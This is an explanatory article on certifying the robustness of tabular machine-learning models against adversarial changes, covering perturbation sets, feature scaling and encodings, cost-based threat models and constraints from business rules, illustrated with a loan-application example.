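# Certified robustness for tabular data: why guarantees scale poorly with mixed features and constraints, and what can be used instead

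## What a robustness certificate promises and what a row of a table contains

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model's decision stays the same under every change to its input in a stated set. Researchers developed such proofs in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets them wrong. Most of that research concerns images, but many models in banking, healthcare and network security work on tables, where each row describes one case, such as a loan application or a network connection, and each column holds one attribute. These models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, describes a fraud detector that could let a fraudulent payment through because the amount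 had changed from 100 euros to 101.

Certificates for tabular data exist, but they are often weak, slow to compute or laborious to specify, or they require a less accurate model. This is partly because proofs about large models are hard in general, and partly because of what a row contains.

### What the proof covers

Let f be the model, x an input and B(x) the perturbation set, meaning all the changed versions of x against which the guarantee should hold. A certificate for x establishes that

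f(x') = f(x) for all x' in B(x).

The set B(x) comes from a threat model, which states what an adversary can change, by how much and at what cost. The usual threat model for an image is a ball, the set of all images within some distance r of the original. Three distances are common. The L0 distance is the number of values that differ, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single value. If an adversary raises one value by 3 and another by 4 and leaves the rest alone, the L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is 5 (the square root of 9 + 16) and the L-infinity distance is 4. The certified radius of an input is the largest r for which a method can prove that the decision holds.

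A ball contains too many images to test one by one, so the proof has to rely on a property of the model. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses one of the simplest, a limit on how much the output can change as the input changes. If a model decides by the sign of a single output f(x), and that output changes by at most K per unit of L2 distance, then the decision at x holds out to a radius of |f(x)|/K. For example, if the output is 0.6 and K = 2, no change to the input smaller than 0.3 can change the sign. For a network with many layers, multiplying the layers' separate limits gives a valid K, but often one so large that the certified radius is almost zero.

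This method is sound, meaning it never certifies a decision that some change in B(x) could overturn. It is incomplete because it can fail to certify a decision that no such change could overturn. When an incomplete method fails to certify an input, the decision may be fragile, or the proof technique may be too weak. Soundness can also be probabilistic. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification for neural networks, separates deterministic methods from probabilistic ones, which may wrongly certify a fragile input with a small probability, typically 0.1%.

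A certificate does not show that a decision is right. A bank's model can wrongly reject an applicant and still have a valid certificate for the rejection. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the method certifies at a given size of change. A useless model can still score well on this measure. A classifier that returns the same class for every input can be certified at every radius, so all its correct answers count towards certified accuracy. For this reason, *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends reading certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy. The problem matters more for tables than for most image collections. In the botnet-traffic data in *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), 99.3% of the rows belong to one class, so a constant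 classifier could reach about 99.3% certified accuracy at any radius without detecting any botnet traffic.

The bank receives x', the form as the applicant filled it in, and wants to know whether the honest version would have led to the same decision. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, point out that the proof must therefore cover the inverse set, all the originals from which x' could have come. For a ball, this is the same as the set of inputs reachable from x', but the two sets differ when changes run in only one direction. If applicants overstate their income and never understate it, a bank that reads 3,300 on the form needs a proof covering the lower incomes that could have been reported as 3,300.

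### Surviving an attack is weaker evidence

The usual alternative to a proof is to attack the model and count how many of its decisions stay the same. Attack tests over-estimate robustness, because a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. Certificates under-estimate it, and Li and colleagues describe the two methods as approaching the true value from opposite sides.

An experiment on loan data shows how large the over-estimate can be. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, trained a neural network on credit requests modelled on those of the American lender Lending Club. They then searched for small changes to 4,000 rejected requests that would get them accepted while still obeying the rules of the data, such as the fixed relation between loan, interest, term and instalment. Projected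 gradient descent, a standard attack from image research, flipped 22.20% of the decisions, but none of the altered requests obeyed the rules. A tester who used only this attack would have recorded the model as perfectly robust. The same attack with the rules built into its objective succeeded on 9.85% of the requests, and a genetic search succeeded on 97.48%.

No later attack can invalidate a sound certificate, as long as the attacker stays inside B(x). However, certified accuracy underestimates the model's robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that, on network traffic, robustness under a fixed attack exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious statistical bound computed from only 200 samples. Some of the gap probably also comes from how inputs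 are counted, since the attack figure leaves out inputs that the model already got wrong, while certified accuracy treats them as failures.

### How well certification works for images

Pixels suit this kind of proof because every pixel value has the same unit and the same range, 0 to 255. A small distance between two images therefore means a small visible difference, whichever pixels change, and a person would give every image in a small ball the same label. The radius of the ball is enough to state the threat model.

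Even on images, the results are modest. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on ImageNet photographs. This method classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from how often each class appears. At an L2 radius of 0.14, it reached a certified accuracy of 56.08%, using 2,000 runs of the model per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. It certified 70.06% of the images in all, so about 14 in every hundred had a certificate for a wrong label. The radius is also small. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it allows a change of about 36 steps out of 255 in one colour value of one pixel, or less than a tenth of a step in each of the 150,528 values of a colour image 224 pixels square. Certified accuracy was 41.12% at radius 0.75, compared with 60.00% at radius zero.

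The deterministic method of Hu and colleagues runs the model once, without sampling. At about the same small radius, it certified 41.2% of ImageNet, using a network with two billion parameters and an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. For radius 1, they trained a separate network, which reached a certified accuracy of 22.4%. The image baseline is therefore a guarantee for roughly half the inputs against very small changes, under a threat model that is easy to specify.

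### A loan application as a model input

Now take a row from a lender's table.

| Column | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 3,000 | numerical |
| Loan amount | 12,000 | numerical |
| Term | 36 months | whole number |
| Interest rate | 1% a month | numerical, set by the lender |
| Monthly instalment | 398.57 | derived from amount, rate and term |
| Instalment-to-income ratio | 13.3% | derived from instalment and income |
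| Employment type | permanent | categorical: permanent, temporary, self-employed, unemployed |
| Region | north | categorical: north, south, east, west |
| Age | 40 | whole number, outside the applicant's control |

These nine columns have no common unit. A change of 1 is trivial in the income column, a year of life in the age column and a doubling of the interest rate in the column between them. Real credit data have the same problem. In a German credit dataset at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the purpose of the loan is categorical and the length of employment is ordinal, so its values have an order but no fixed spacing. The amount, in Deutschmarks, was transformed in an undisclosed way, so a radius in that column cannot be converted back into money.

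Most models can use categories only in numerical form. One-hot encoding represents a categorical feature with K values as K columns, exactly one of which is 1. Permanent employment becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and self-employment (0, 0, 1, 0). *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) notes that switching from one to the other changes exactly two positions. No valid value lies in between. An image-style perturbation that changes every column slightly produces something like (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), which describes no applicant. Encoding also affects the L0 distance, because the same switch counts as one change in the original table and two in the encoded one.

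A change to a single feature can reflect a major change in the applicant's life. Going from employed to unemployed is an L0 distance of 1, the smallest possible change, but Dyrmishi and colleagues observe that a lender would then be right to reject the application. Requiring f(x') = f(x) is therefore wrong in this case. A small distance is a fair indication that the decision should stay the same for pixels but not for employment status, so someone who knows lending has to specify which changes should not affect the decision.

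Other columns should not change at all. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) gives height, credit history and home address as examples of attributes that an attacker cannot change, or can change only with great difficulty. It adds that missing values are common in tables. The derived columns change only when the columns they are computed from change. An applicant who asks for a smaller loan, for example, also lowers the instalment and the ratio. Applicants often do not know that such columns exist, because the lender computes them internally after receiving the form, as Simonetto and colleagues describe in *TabularBench*.

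Data types, business rules and relations between columns determine which inputs can occur. These inputs form the feasible set, which can be complicated. In *TabularBench*, the credit dataset has 28 columns and 9 rules that relate them, the botnet dataset has 756 columns and 360 rules, and the malware dataset has 24,222 columns but only 7 rules, most of which involve a great many columns.

### Decision trees and tree ensembles

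People also use different models for tables than for images. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is below 2,500, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. A random forest averages them, and a gradient-boosted model adds them up. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) works through a toy model of loan eligibility with three boosted trees over income, race and age. The trees return 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72 for one 40-year-old applicant. Their sum, 2.27, converts to a confidence of about 0.91 that the applicant is eligible.

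Each leaf corresponds to a box, which is a range of values for every column, and the output is constant across all rows that reach the same leaf in each tree. The three trees have three, four and two leaves, so there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. An exact proof is possible in principle because the number of boxes is finite. But each additional tree multiplies the number of combinations by its number of leaves, and practical ensembles have far more than three trees.

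Much of the work on certification assumes tree ensembles, which were for years the most accurate models for tables. Tabular foundation models now hold the top places in the TabArena ranking of 99 methods on 51 datasets that *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces. These are large networks trained in advance for use on many different tables, and unlike tree ensembles, they cannot be certified by checking a finite list of boxes.

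### Four senses of "scaling poorly"

People who complain that certificates scale poorly can mean quite different things, and a remedy for one complaint may aggravate another.

Running time is the most familiar obstacle. Complete verification is NP-complete for common neural networks, so every known algorithm can become extremely slow as the network grows. Trees are easier to verify in practice, but the time required varies widely. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, with random forests taking about ten times as long as boosted trees at default settings.

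A method can run faster by solving an easier problem, but the bound then becomes loose, so the certified radius falls well short of the true one or the method certifies nothing. Li and colleagues regard this trade-off between speed and tightness as the main obstacle in the field. They cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would certify. Tables add a second source of looseness when B(x) includes rows that cannot occur, such as one whose instalment is inconsistent with the loan amount, because the proof must then cover changes that no applicant could make.

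Certified accuracy can also drop because the model faces more real threats, rather than because the proof is loose. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tests a linear classifier on US census data. With the categories fixed, certificates extended to an L2 radius of 1.9 in the numerical columns at over 30% certified accuracy. Once two categories could change as well, none extended beyond 0.75. Allowing those changes adds real threats, so a reader cannot tell from the drop alone how much of it a better proof could recover.

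Specifying what an attacker can change takes little effort for images. For the loan application, somebody has to decide column by column what can change, in which direction and at what cost. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) estimates the dollar cost of changing each column and weighs it against the adversary's gain, which for a loan applicant is the credit amount. People find relations between columns even harder to specify, so the attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) mines them from the data. This saves labour, but a mined rule may be false. If it excludes an unusual application that can occur, a certificate that relies on the rule does not cover that application.

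Finally, models that admit a proof are often less accurate than models trained without regard to one. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts to obey five global properties, which are rules that hold for all inputs, not just those near a given one. A useful example of such a rule is that, other things being equal, an account with more followers should never be rated more suspicious. The detector's true positive rate was 5.4% lower than that of an ordinary boosted-tree model, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher. An operator using it would miss somewhat more spam today, but the rules would still hold when spammers changed their behaviour.

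## How to measure a small change when columns have different units

The simplest perturbation set for the loan application is a ball, as for images. Because the raw columns have no common unit, data scientists rescale the numerical ones before training and state the radius in the rescaled units. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), for example, uses loan approval as an illustration but sets a single limit on the size of the perturbation for the whole row. Rescaling gives the columns an apparent common unit, but the size of that unit in each column's original units depends on the other applicants in the table.

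### What a change of 0.1 means

Min-max scaling maps the smallest value in a column to 0 and the largest to 1, so a change of 0.1 is a tenth of the range. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread, so a change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. Suppose the lender has 1,000 past applicants. Their incomes run from 500 to 10,500, with a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 1,500. Their ages run from 18 to 78, with a standard deviation of 12 years, and their loan terms run from 12 to 60 months, with a standard deviation of 14 months.

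| Column | 0.1 after min-max scaling | 0.1 after standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 1,000 | 150 |
| Age | 6 years | 1.2 years |
| Term | 4.8 months | 1.4 months |

With min-max scaling, a certificate at an L-infinity radius of 0.1 covers incomes from 2,000 to 4,000 for the applicant who earns 3,000. It also covers ages from 34 to 46, which the lender does not need. If the lender offers terms only in whole years, the certificate covers no change of term, because going from 36 to 48 months is a change of 0.25. An L2 radius also sets an exchange rate between columns. One year of age counts as much as 167 of monthly income after min-max scaling and 125 after standardisation, and neither rate reflects anything an applicant can do.

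Adding one applicant who earns 100,500 a month increases the income range from 10,000 to 100,000, so 0.1 on the min-max scale now means 10,000 instead of 1,000. The standard deviation rises to about 3,426, so 0.1 in standardised units means 343 instead of 150. Certified radii shrink as a result. If a model rejects everyone who earns less than 2,500, the applicant who earns 3,000 is 500 above the threshold, which is 0.05 on the old min-max scale but 0.005 on the new one. Readers therefore can't interpret a certified radius for a table without the scaling constants.

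*CaFA* (2025), an attack on neural networks for tabular data, measures changes in standardised units because changes of the same size take different effort in columns with different ranges. This is better than using raw units, but a column's spread reflects how much people differ, which can be unrelated to how easily one person can change their own value. For example, applicants' ages vary widely, but no applicant can change their age.

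### What encodings do to distance

Switching category changes two one-hot columns by 1 each, so the switch has an L2 distance of √2 (about 1.41) and an L-infinity distance of 1. In these columns, a certificate with an L2 radius below √2 covers no change of category, only in-between values that no applicant can have.

An L2 radius of 1.5 allows one category switch, but then leaves only 0.5 for all the numerical columns together, because 1.5² − 2 = 0.5². In L-infinity distance, any number of simultaneous switches has size 1, which is also the full range of every numerical column after min-max scaling. The ball therefore contains no category switch until its radius reaches 1, and it then contains every row within the observed ranges, so a certificate of that size would mean that the model gives all those rows the same answer.

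Standardising the one-hot columns as well makes the distance depend on how common each category is. If half the applicants have permanent jobs, 30% have temporary ones and 2% are unemployed, the L2 distance from permanent to temporary is about 3.0, and from permanent to unemployed about 7.4. The second distance is larger only because few applicants are unemployed.

Ordinal encoding replaces categories with whole numbers, which adds distances that the categories themselves don't have. If north = 0, south = 1, east = 2 and west = 3, moving from north to west is three times as far as moving from north to south. After min-max scaling, neighbouring regions are a third apart, while neighbouring values in a column with 100 categories are about 0.01 apart. An L-infinity radius of 0.1 then allows no change of region, but it allows a move of up to nine categories in either direction in the 100-category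 column. Which categories are neighbours may depend on alphabetical order. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos used this encoding for their experiments in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* and acknowledge that it turns equally distant categories into points on a line.

### A separate range for each column

The most direct remedy is to give each column its own limits. If an attacker can lower column j by at most l_j and raise it by at most h_j, the perturbation set is a box:

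x_j − l_j ≤ x'_j ≤ x_j + h_j for every column j.

A bound is one-sided when one of its limits is zero. A lender might let income rise by up to 300 but not fall, and set both limits for age to zero. A categorical column gets a list of permitted values instead. Someone who knows the business has to choose two limits for each numerical column, which makes 56 numbers for a table with 28 such columns.

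Boxes work well with tree ensembles, whose leaves are also boxes, and with methods that pass a range of values through a neural network layer by layer. They work badly with L2 methods. If each of d columns can move by 1 in either direction, a ball around the row needs a radius of √d, or about 5.3 for 28 columns, to contain the whole box. If columns can move in only one direction, much of that ball covers changes that cannot occur.

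Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, built such boxes into the training of boosted trees that detect spam links on Twitter. For each of 25 columns, they rated the attacker's cost of increasing the value and of decreasing it as negligible, low, medium or high. Spammers can easily put more domains on each server that hosts their landing pages, but to put fewer on each they have to rent more takedown-resistant servers, which are expensive. In one of 19 settings, the attacker could change a column by up to 12% of its maximum if the cost was negligible, 6% if it was low, 3% if it was medium, and not at all if it was high.

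An exact solver then found the smallest change that would let each test input evade detection, with every change weighted by its class. On average, this weighted change was 10.6 times as large as for an ordinarily trained model. Accuracy fell from 99.38% to 96.54%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.89% to 4.09%, so the number of harmless links flagged rose from about 630 to about 2,900 of the 71,070 in the test set.

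Trees trained against a uniform L-infinity radius of 0.1 were even harder to evade, at 15.6 times the original cost, but they flagged 11.96% of harmless links. Cost-aware ranges gave a better trade-off between false positives and evasion cost. One cost-aware model had a false positive rate of 2.65%, compared with 5.49% for a uniform radius of 0.03, and a higher evasion cost under all four cost weightings that Chen and colleagues tried. Wider ranges did not reliably help. When Chen and colleagues raised the largest range from 12% to 32% and the others in proportion, the evasion cost fell by about two thirds.

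### Weighted norms

A box lets every column reach its limit at the same time. A weighted norm makes the columns compete for one allowance:

√(w_1²δ_1² + ... + w_d²δ_d²) ≤ r,

where δ_j is the change in column j and w_j is its weight. A large weight makes a column expensive to change. The norm needs one weight per column and rules out no L2 method, because it amounts to multiplying each column by its weight and using an ordinary ball. However, it cannot make an increase cheaper than a decrease.

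The Mahalanobis distance also takes correlations into account. It is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where δ is the vector of changes and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the columns vary together. Suppose that income and loan amount, both standardised, have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 3.16, because few applicants differ in that way. The ordinary L2 distance is 1.41 in both cases. Σ comes straight from the data, but a full set of one-hot columns always sums to 1, so Σ has no inverse until someone drops a column or adjusts the matrix. The distance also can't enforce an exact relation, such as the formula for the instalment, because a correlation is only a tendency.

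In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) tested weighted sets on malware, credit and spam data. They trained neural networks to withstand attacks within these sets and compared them with networks trained on uniform L2 balls of about the same average size. The defence success rate against an attack that rewrites malicious PDF files was 11.1% for an ordinary network, 87.4% for one trained on uniform balls, and 92.9% for one trained with the Mahalanobis distance among harmless files. The weighted sets also gave better results at every size on German credit data, but the team had first dropped the categorical columns without a natural order, leaving 12 of the 20 columns.

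Erdemir and colleagues issued certificates only for the spam detector. They used linear programming to bound the network's output and, for the same network, certified 34.72% of 1,000 spam accounts under a uniform perturbation set and 80.2% under a Mahalanobis set. They interpret the higher percentage as a tighter bound, but it could also mean that the Mahalanobis set contains fewer harmful changes. Comparing two networks under the same set is fairer. Training with the Mahalanobis distance raised the certified share from 34.72% to 42.95% under the uniform set, and from 80.2% to 81.3% under the Mahalanobis set.

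The weights can also depend on how much each column matters to the prediction. Erdemir and colleagues allowed larger changes in columns that correlate strongly with the outcome, while some earlier attacks on tabular data allowed larger changes in columns that correlate weakly with it. Neither rule measures how hard a column is to change.

### Counting columns and adding up costs

The L0 distance avoids differences in scale by counting the columns that change. It requires only a maximum number of changed columns and a list of the columns an attacker can reach. But raising income from 3,000 to 3,001 counts the same as raising it to 300,000, so the proof must cover every possible value in the changed columns. Methods that rely on small numerical changes cannot do this, so L0 certificates need different techniques. The maximum may also have to be large, since the successful attacks in *CaFA*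 that respected the rules of the data changed 15–30% of the columns on average, which would be four to eight columns in a table of 28.

A cost budget B replaces distance with money or effort. Each change in column j has a price c_j, and the perturbation set contains the feasible rows for which

c_1(x_1, x'_1) + ... + c_d(x_d, x'_d) ≤ B.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, argues for measuring a change by what it costs the attacker. Image researchers usually ask whether a person would notice a change. Nobody can say whether switching a payment from an Android phone to an iPhone is noticeable, but the switch has a price. Prices can differ between increases and decreases and between pairs of categories, and they add up across columns. If pushing any one of five columns to its limit costs 500, an attacker with 500 can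 push only one of them that far. A box with the same limits would also contain the row with all five columns at their limits, which costs 2,500.

The defender needs only a lower bound on the cost of each possible change. If the real costs are higher than assumed, the proof covers more rows than attackers can reach, but if they are lower, attackers can reach rows it doesn't cover. Exact solvers for tree ensembles can use a linear cost instead of a distance. Methods limited to boxes or balls need one that contains every row within the attacker's budget, which keeps the proof sound but makes it looser. Kireev and colleagues built a similar enclosure to train neural networks by assuming that every change of category costs as much as the cheapest one. They tested the resulting models with attacks but did not certify them.

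Attackers also consider what they stand to gain. If an attacker gains g(x) from a successful change to row x and wants a profit of at least τ, the budget for that row is g(x) − τ. A fraudster will spend more to get a payment of 2,000 through than one of 200, so the larger payment needs a stronger certificate. The defender must estimate the gains as well as the costs, but any proof method that handles a cost budget can also handle one that varies between rows. This formula assumes that the attacker cannot change the gain, but a loan applicant can increase it by asking for more money.

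The choice between these threat models changes the results considerably. On data from about 3,400 Twitter accounts, attacks on bot detectors succeeded 80.24% of the time with a limit of $1,000 per account, but only 21.63% of the time when the attacker had to at least break even. On card payments, the break-even attacker succeeded more often, at 56.22% compared with 45.32% for a limit of $10. Training a model against the wrong attacker can even do harm. On home-loan data, training against a fixed budget of 4,000 increased the profit of an attacker who weighed cost against gain.

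Kireev and colleagues also tried setting every column that the attacker can change to zero, which makes the model immune under the assumed threat model without needing a proof. Compared with an ordinary model, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 77.3% on the Twitter data, from 75.5% to 68.5% on card payments, and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans, where the attacker could change 28 of the 33 columns and random guessing scores 50.1%. A certified model should at least be more accurate than one that ignores these columns.

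When each column in a table has only a few possible values, a search can find exactly which evasion takes the least effort. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) does this for websites described by 30 columns with three values each. It measures effort by time, with one unit for a change that takes a phisher up to a day and four for one that takes weeks, such as building up a site's traffic. The search tries changes in order of total effort, so the first evasion it finds takes the least. That total effort is in effect a certified radius, although it covers only changes that make a site look more legitimate. The search took a median of 0.3 seconds per site.

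For all four types of model, the cheapest evasion had a median cost of 2 units, although every model had separated phishing from legitimate sites almost perfectly in ordinary tests. The three most frequently changed columns accounted for at least 78% of the changes. The radius is therefore small because cheap attacks exist, and a better proof method could not enlarge it. Allagan and colleagues conclude that defenders have to remove the columns that are cheap to change or make them harder to manipulate.

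### Finding out what a change costs

Researchers mostly assume, rather than measure, how hard each attribute is to change. In strategic classification, the study of people who adapt to a decision rule, they usually use the Mahalanobis distance to represent how hard a change is, according to *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026). *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) estimates the covariance matrix for this distance from training data collected before anyone tried to influence the model. Such data show which attributes vary together, but not how hard they are for a person to change.

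*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment that measured the costs of changing behaviour among 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them to change particular behaviours. The team inferred the costs from how strongly people responded, then used them to build scoring rules. The predictive performance of these rules fell by about 8% when participants learned them, compared with 23% for standard rules.

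The newer appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) shows how widely the costs of changing different behaviours vary. The estimated cost parameter, in cents per squared unit of change, was 0.03 for sending texts, 0.48 for making calls and 1.11 for receiving them. For some behaviours it was in the millions or higher, probably because participants hardly responded to payment. The researchers also tried a cheaper method, asking people hypothetical questions. Across seven behaviours, the costs measured in the experiment differed by a factor of about 100, while the survey costs differed by a factor of only 1.5. Receiving texts was the second-cheapest behaviour to change in the experiment but the second most expensive in the survey.

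Rough cost estimates may still be enough to design a scoring rule. For predicting income with a published rule, the expected error was $3.88 for a standard rule, $3.64 for one based on survey estimates of costs and $3.59 for one based on measured costs. A certificate is more demanding because it needs a lower bound on the cost for whoever finds the change easiest, which can be far below the average cost. Costs may also change once a model is in use. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) treats them as uncertain and dependent on the decision rule. If that is right, a lender has to check its cost estimates again whenever it changes the model.

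### The radius for images is a convention too

People can check the radius of an image threat model by looking at the perturbed images, even if every threat model is arguably arbitrary. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 is common for natural images, while *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for medical ones and finds the same overall trends at 8/255. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that changes to ballot images were imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255. A weighted norm for nine numerical columns has a radius and eight exchange rates between columns, which nobody can check by looking at a row. Market prices and field experiments can provide a check, but this is much more expensive.

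Gerlach and colleagues note that earlier work on trees had picked perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset. They choose the size automatically by training an ordinary random forest and looking for the L-infinity radius at which attacks overturn about 10% of its correct decisions. This gives different training methods a common test, but the size depends on how fragile the forest is, not on what an attacker could do. On census, credit and fraud data, deeper trees tended to give a smaller radius, so a more fragile reference forest led to an easier test.

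*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting robustness as a curve over all sizes of change instead of at a single size. *Robustness quantification* (2025) similarly measures robustness to changes in the probability distribution behind a classifier by the smallest change that alters a prediction. It points out that this avoids having to choose a correct size, but that the changes can still be defined in many ways. Tabular data has the same problem, because a curve over L-infinity radii for the loan data would treat six years of age as equal to 1,000 in monthly income at every radius.

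## Business rules and derived columns: which changes are possible

A ball, a box or a cost budget limits how far a row can move, but it usually allows some rows that cannot occur. For example, if an application is for a loan of 12,000 and the box lets the amount fall by 1,000 and the instalment by 40, the box includes an application for 11,000 with the instalment for 12,000.

Most researchers take only some of these limits into account. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 38 respected structural limits such as data types and ranges, and 33 considered which columns an attacker can change. Only 13 did both and also respected relations between columns.

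### Types of constraint

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts constraints into ranges, data types, unchangeable columns and relations between columns. The table below divides some of these further. Most of the non-lending examples come from that paper's phishing and botnet datasets, but blood type and number of children come from Mathov and colleagues.

| Constraint | Loan application | Other tables |
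|---|---|---|
| Range | Age is at least 18 | A network packet has at most 1,500 bytes |
| Whole number | The term is a whole number of months | A person has a whole number of children |
| Unchangeable column | Age | Blood type |
| One-way change | The number of past loans can rise but not fall | An attacker can add network connections but not remove them |
| Linear relation | Open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts | A hostname is no longer than the web address containing it |
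| Non-linear equality | The instalment follows from amount, rate and term | Body mass index is weight divided by height squared |
| If-then rule | If the applicant is unemployed, time in the current job is zero | If a web address contains "http", it contains a slash |

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) expresses each constraint as an inequality, g_j(x) ≤ b_j. An equality becomes two inequalities. A rule such as "if a > 0 then b > 0" needs an "or", because it means that a ≤ 0 or b > 0. Simonetto and colleagues use a small formal language that joins comparisons with "and" and "or". Its formulas can also refer to the original row, so x'_j ≥ x_j means that column j cannot decrease.

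Constraints on a single column are easy to combine with a box. A range shortens one side, an unchangeable column removes a dimension, and a whole-number rule leaves a grid of points. Relations between columns are harder to combine with it. A linear relation slices the box at an angle, a non-linear equality leaves only a curved surface inside it, and an if-then rule can split it into separate pieces. Proof methods designed for boxes or balls cannot represent these shapes exactly, though some solvers accept relations as extra conditions.

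### Guarantees over the feasible set

Some rules concern the change and others concern the row. Whether age can change depends on the original applicant, so that rule belongs in the perturbation set B(x). The instalment formula holds for every application, so it helps to define the feasible set F. A certificate can then cover either of two sets:

f(x') = f(x) for all x' in B(x), or

f(x') = f(x) for all x' in B(x) ∩ F.

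A proof over B(x) also covers B(x) ∩ F, which is the smaller set. The reverse does not hold, and the difference can decide whether a certificate exists at all. Suppose that a model scores applications as

1 + loan/10,000 − instalment/300

and approves those that score at least 0.8. The original application, for 12,000 with an instalment of 398.57, scores 0.871. With a loan of 11,000 the instalment falls to 365.36 and the score rises to 0.882, and every loan in between scores between these two values. The approval is therefore safe against any such change.

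The box of all loans from 11,000 to 12,000 and all instalments from 365.36 to 398.57 has a corner that combines a loan of 11,000 with an instalment of 398.57. The model scores this row 0.771 and rejects it, so no sound method can certify the approval over the whole box, however tight its bounds. But the rows that can occur lie on a straight line between two opposite corners, and the model approves all of them.

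### Opposite errors in attacks and certificates

A certificate that ignores the rules is still sound, but it makes the model look more fragile than it is. An attack that ignores the rules usually makes the model look more robust than it is. Projected gradient descent changes many columns slightly, and the altered columns almost never satisfy an exact equality, so a tester who discards the invalid rows finds few successful attacks.

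Simonetto and colleagues found an extreme case in 2021 with a neural network that detects botnet traffic. Projected gradient descent made the network misclassify all 389 botnet rows in the test, but none of the altered rows obeyed the rules. The team then used a mathematical solver to find a valid row close to each altered one, but the network classified every repaired row correctly. A genetic search that optimized for misclassification, small changes and valid rows together succeeded on all 389. Running only gradient descent and discarding the invalid rows would therefore have given an attack success rate of 0%, even though a valid attack existed for every row.

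Some testers instead count invalid rows as successful attacks, which can make a model look more fragile than it is. Silva and colleagues criticise this practice. In the 2021 experiments, the genetic search got a random forest to misclassify all 1,308 malware files, but it found a valid alteration within the distance limit for only 39.30% of them. For the other 60.70%, a certificate over B(x) ∩ F might still exist.

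If a certificate relies on the rules, a single false rule among hundreds can leave possible rows uncovered. For example, the limit of 1,500 bytes per packet is the usual setting for Ethernet, but some networks allow larger packets. Dropping a doubtful rule never makes a certificate unsound, though it may make the certificate looser.

Even a correct formula can cause this problem. At 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment on a loan of 11,000 is 365.3574, which the lender's system stores as 365.36. A constraint that requires exact equality excludes the stored row, which is what the model receives. The rule therefore needs a tolerance of at least 0.005.

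### One change to the loan, three changed columns

The instalment on a loan of L at a monthly rate r over T months is

L × r(1 + r)^T / ((1 + r)^T − 1).

At 1% over 36 months, the multiplier on L is 0.033214. If the applicant asks for 11,000 instead of 12,000 and changes nothing else, the model receives the following values.

| Column | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 12,000 | 11,000 |
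| Monthly instalment | 398.57 | 365.36 |
| Instalment-to-income ratio | 0.133 | 0.122 |

The applicant changed one entry on the form, but the L0 distance between the two rows is 3. Covering this request requires a certificate for at least three changed columns, and such a certificate must also cover simultaneous changes to income, age and region, with any values in each. An applicant who changes both the amount and the income alters four columns, which a certificate for three does not cover.

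The lender's reaction can change more columns. Suppose it charges 0.9% a month on loans below 11,500. The smaller request then also lowers the interest rate, the instalment falls to 359.08, and four columns change. In their credit data, Simonetto and colleagues treat the 19 columns under the lender's control as unchangeable. This is safe only if applicants cannot influence those columns indirectly. If the rate depends on the amount, holding the rate fixed excludes rows that will occur.

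It is therefore better to define the threat model on the raw inputs and carry it through the feature pipeline, the code that turns a form into a row for the model. Let z be the form, R(z) the set of changed forms and φ the pipeline. The guarantee becomes

f(φ(z')) = f(φ(z)) for all z' in R(z).

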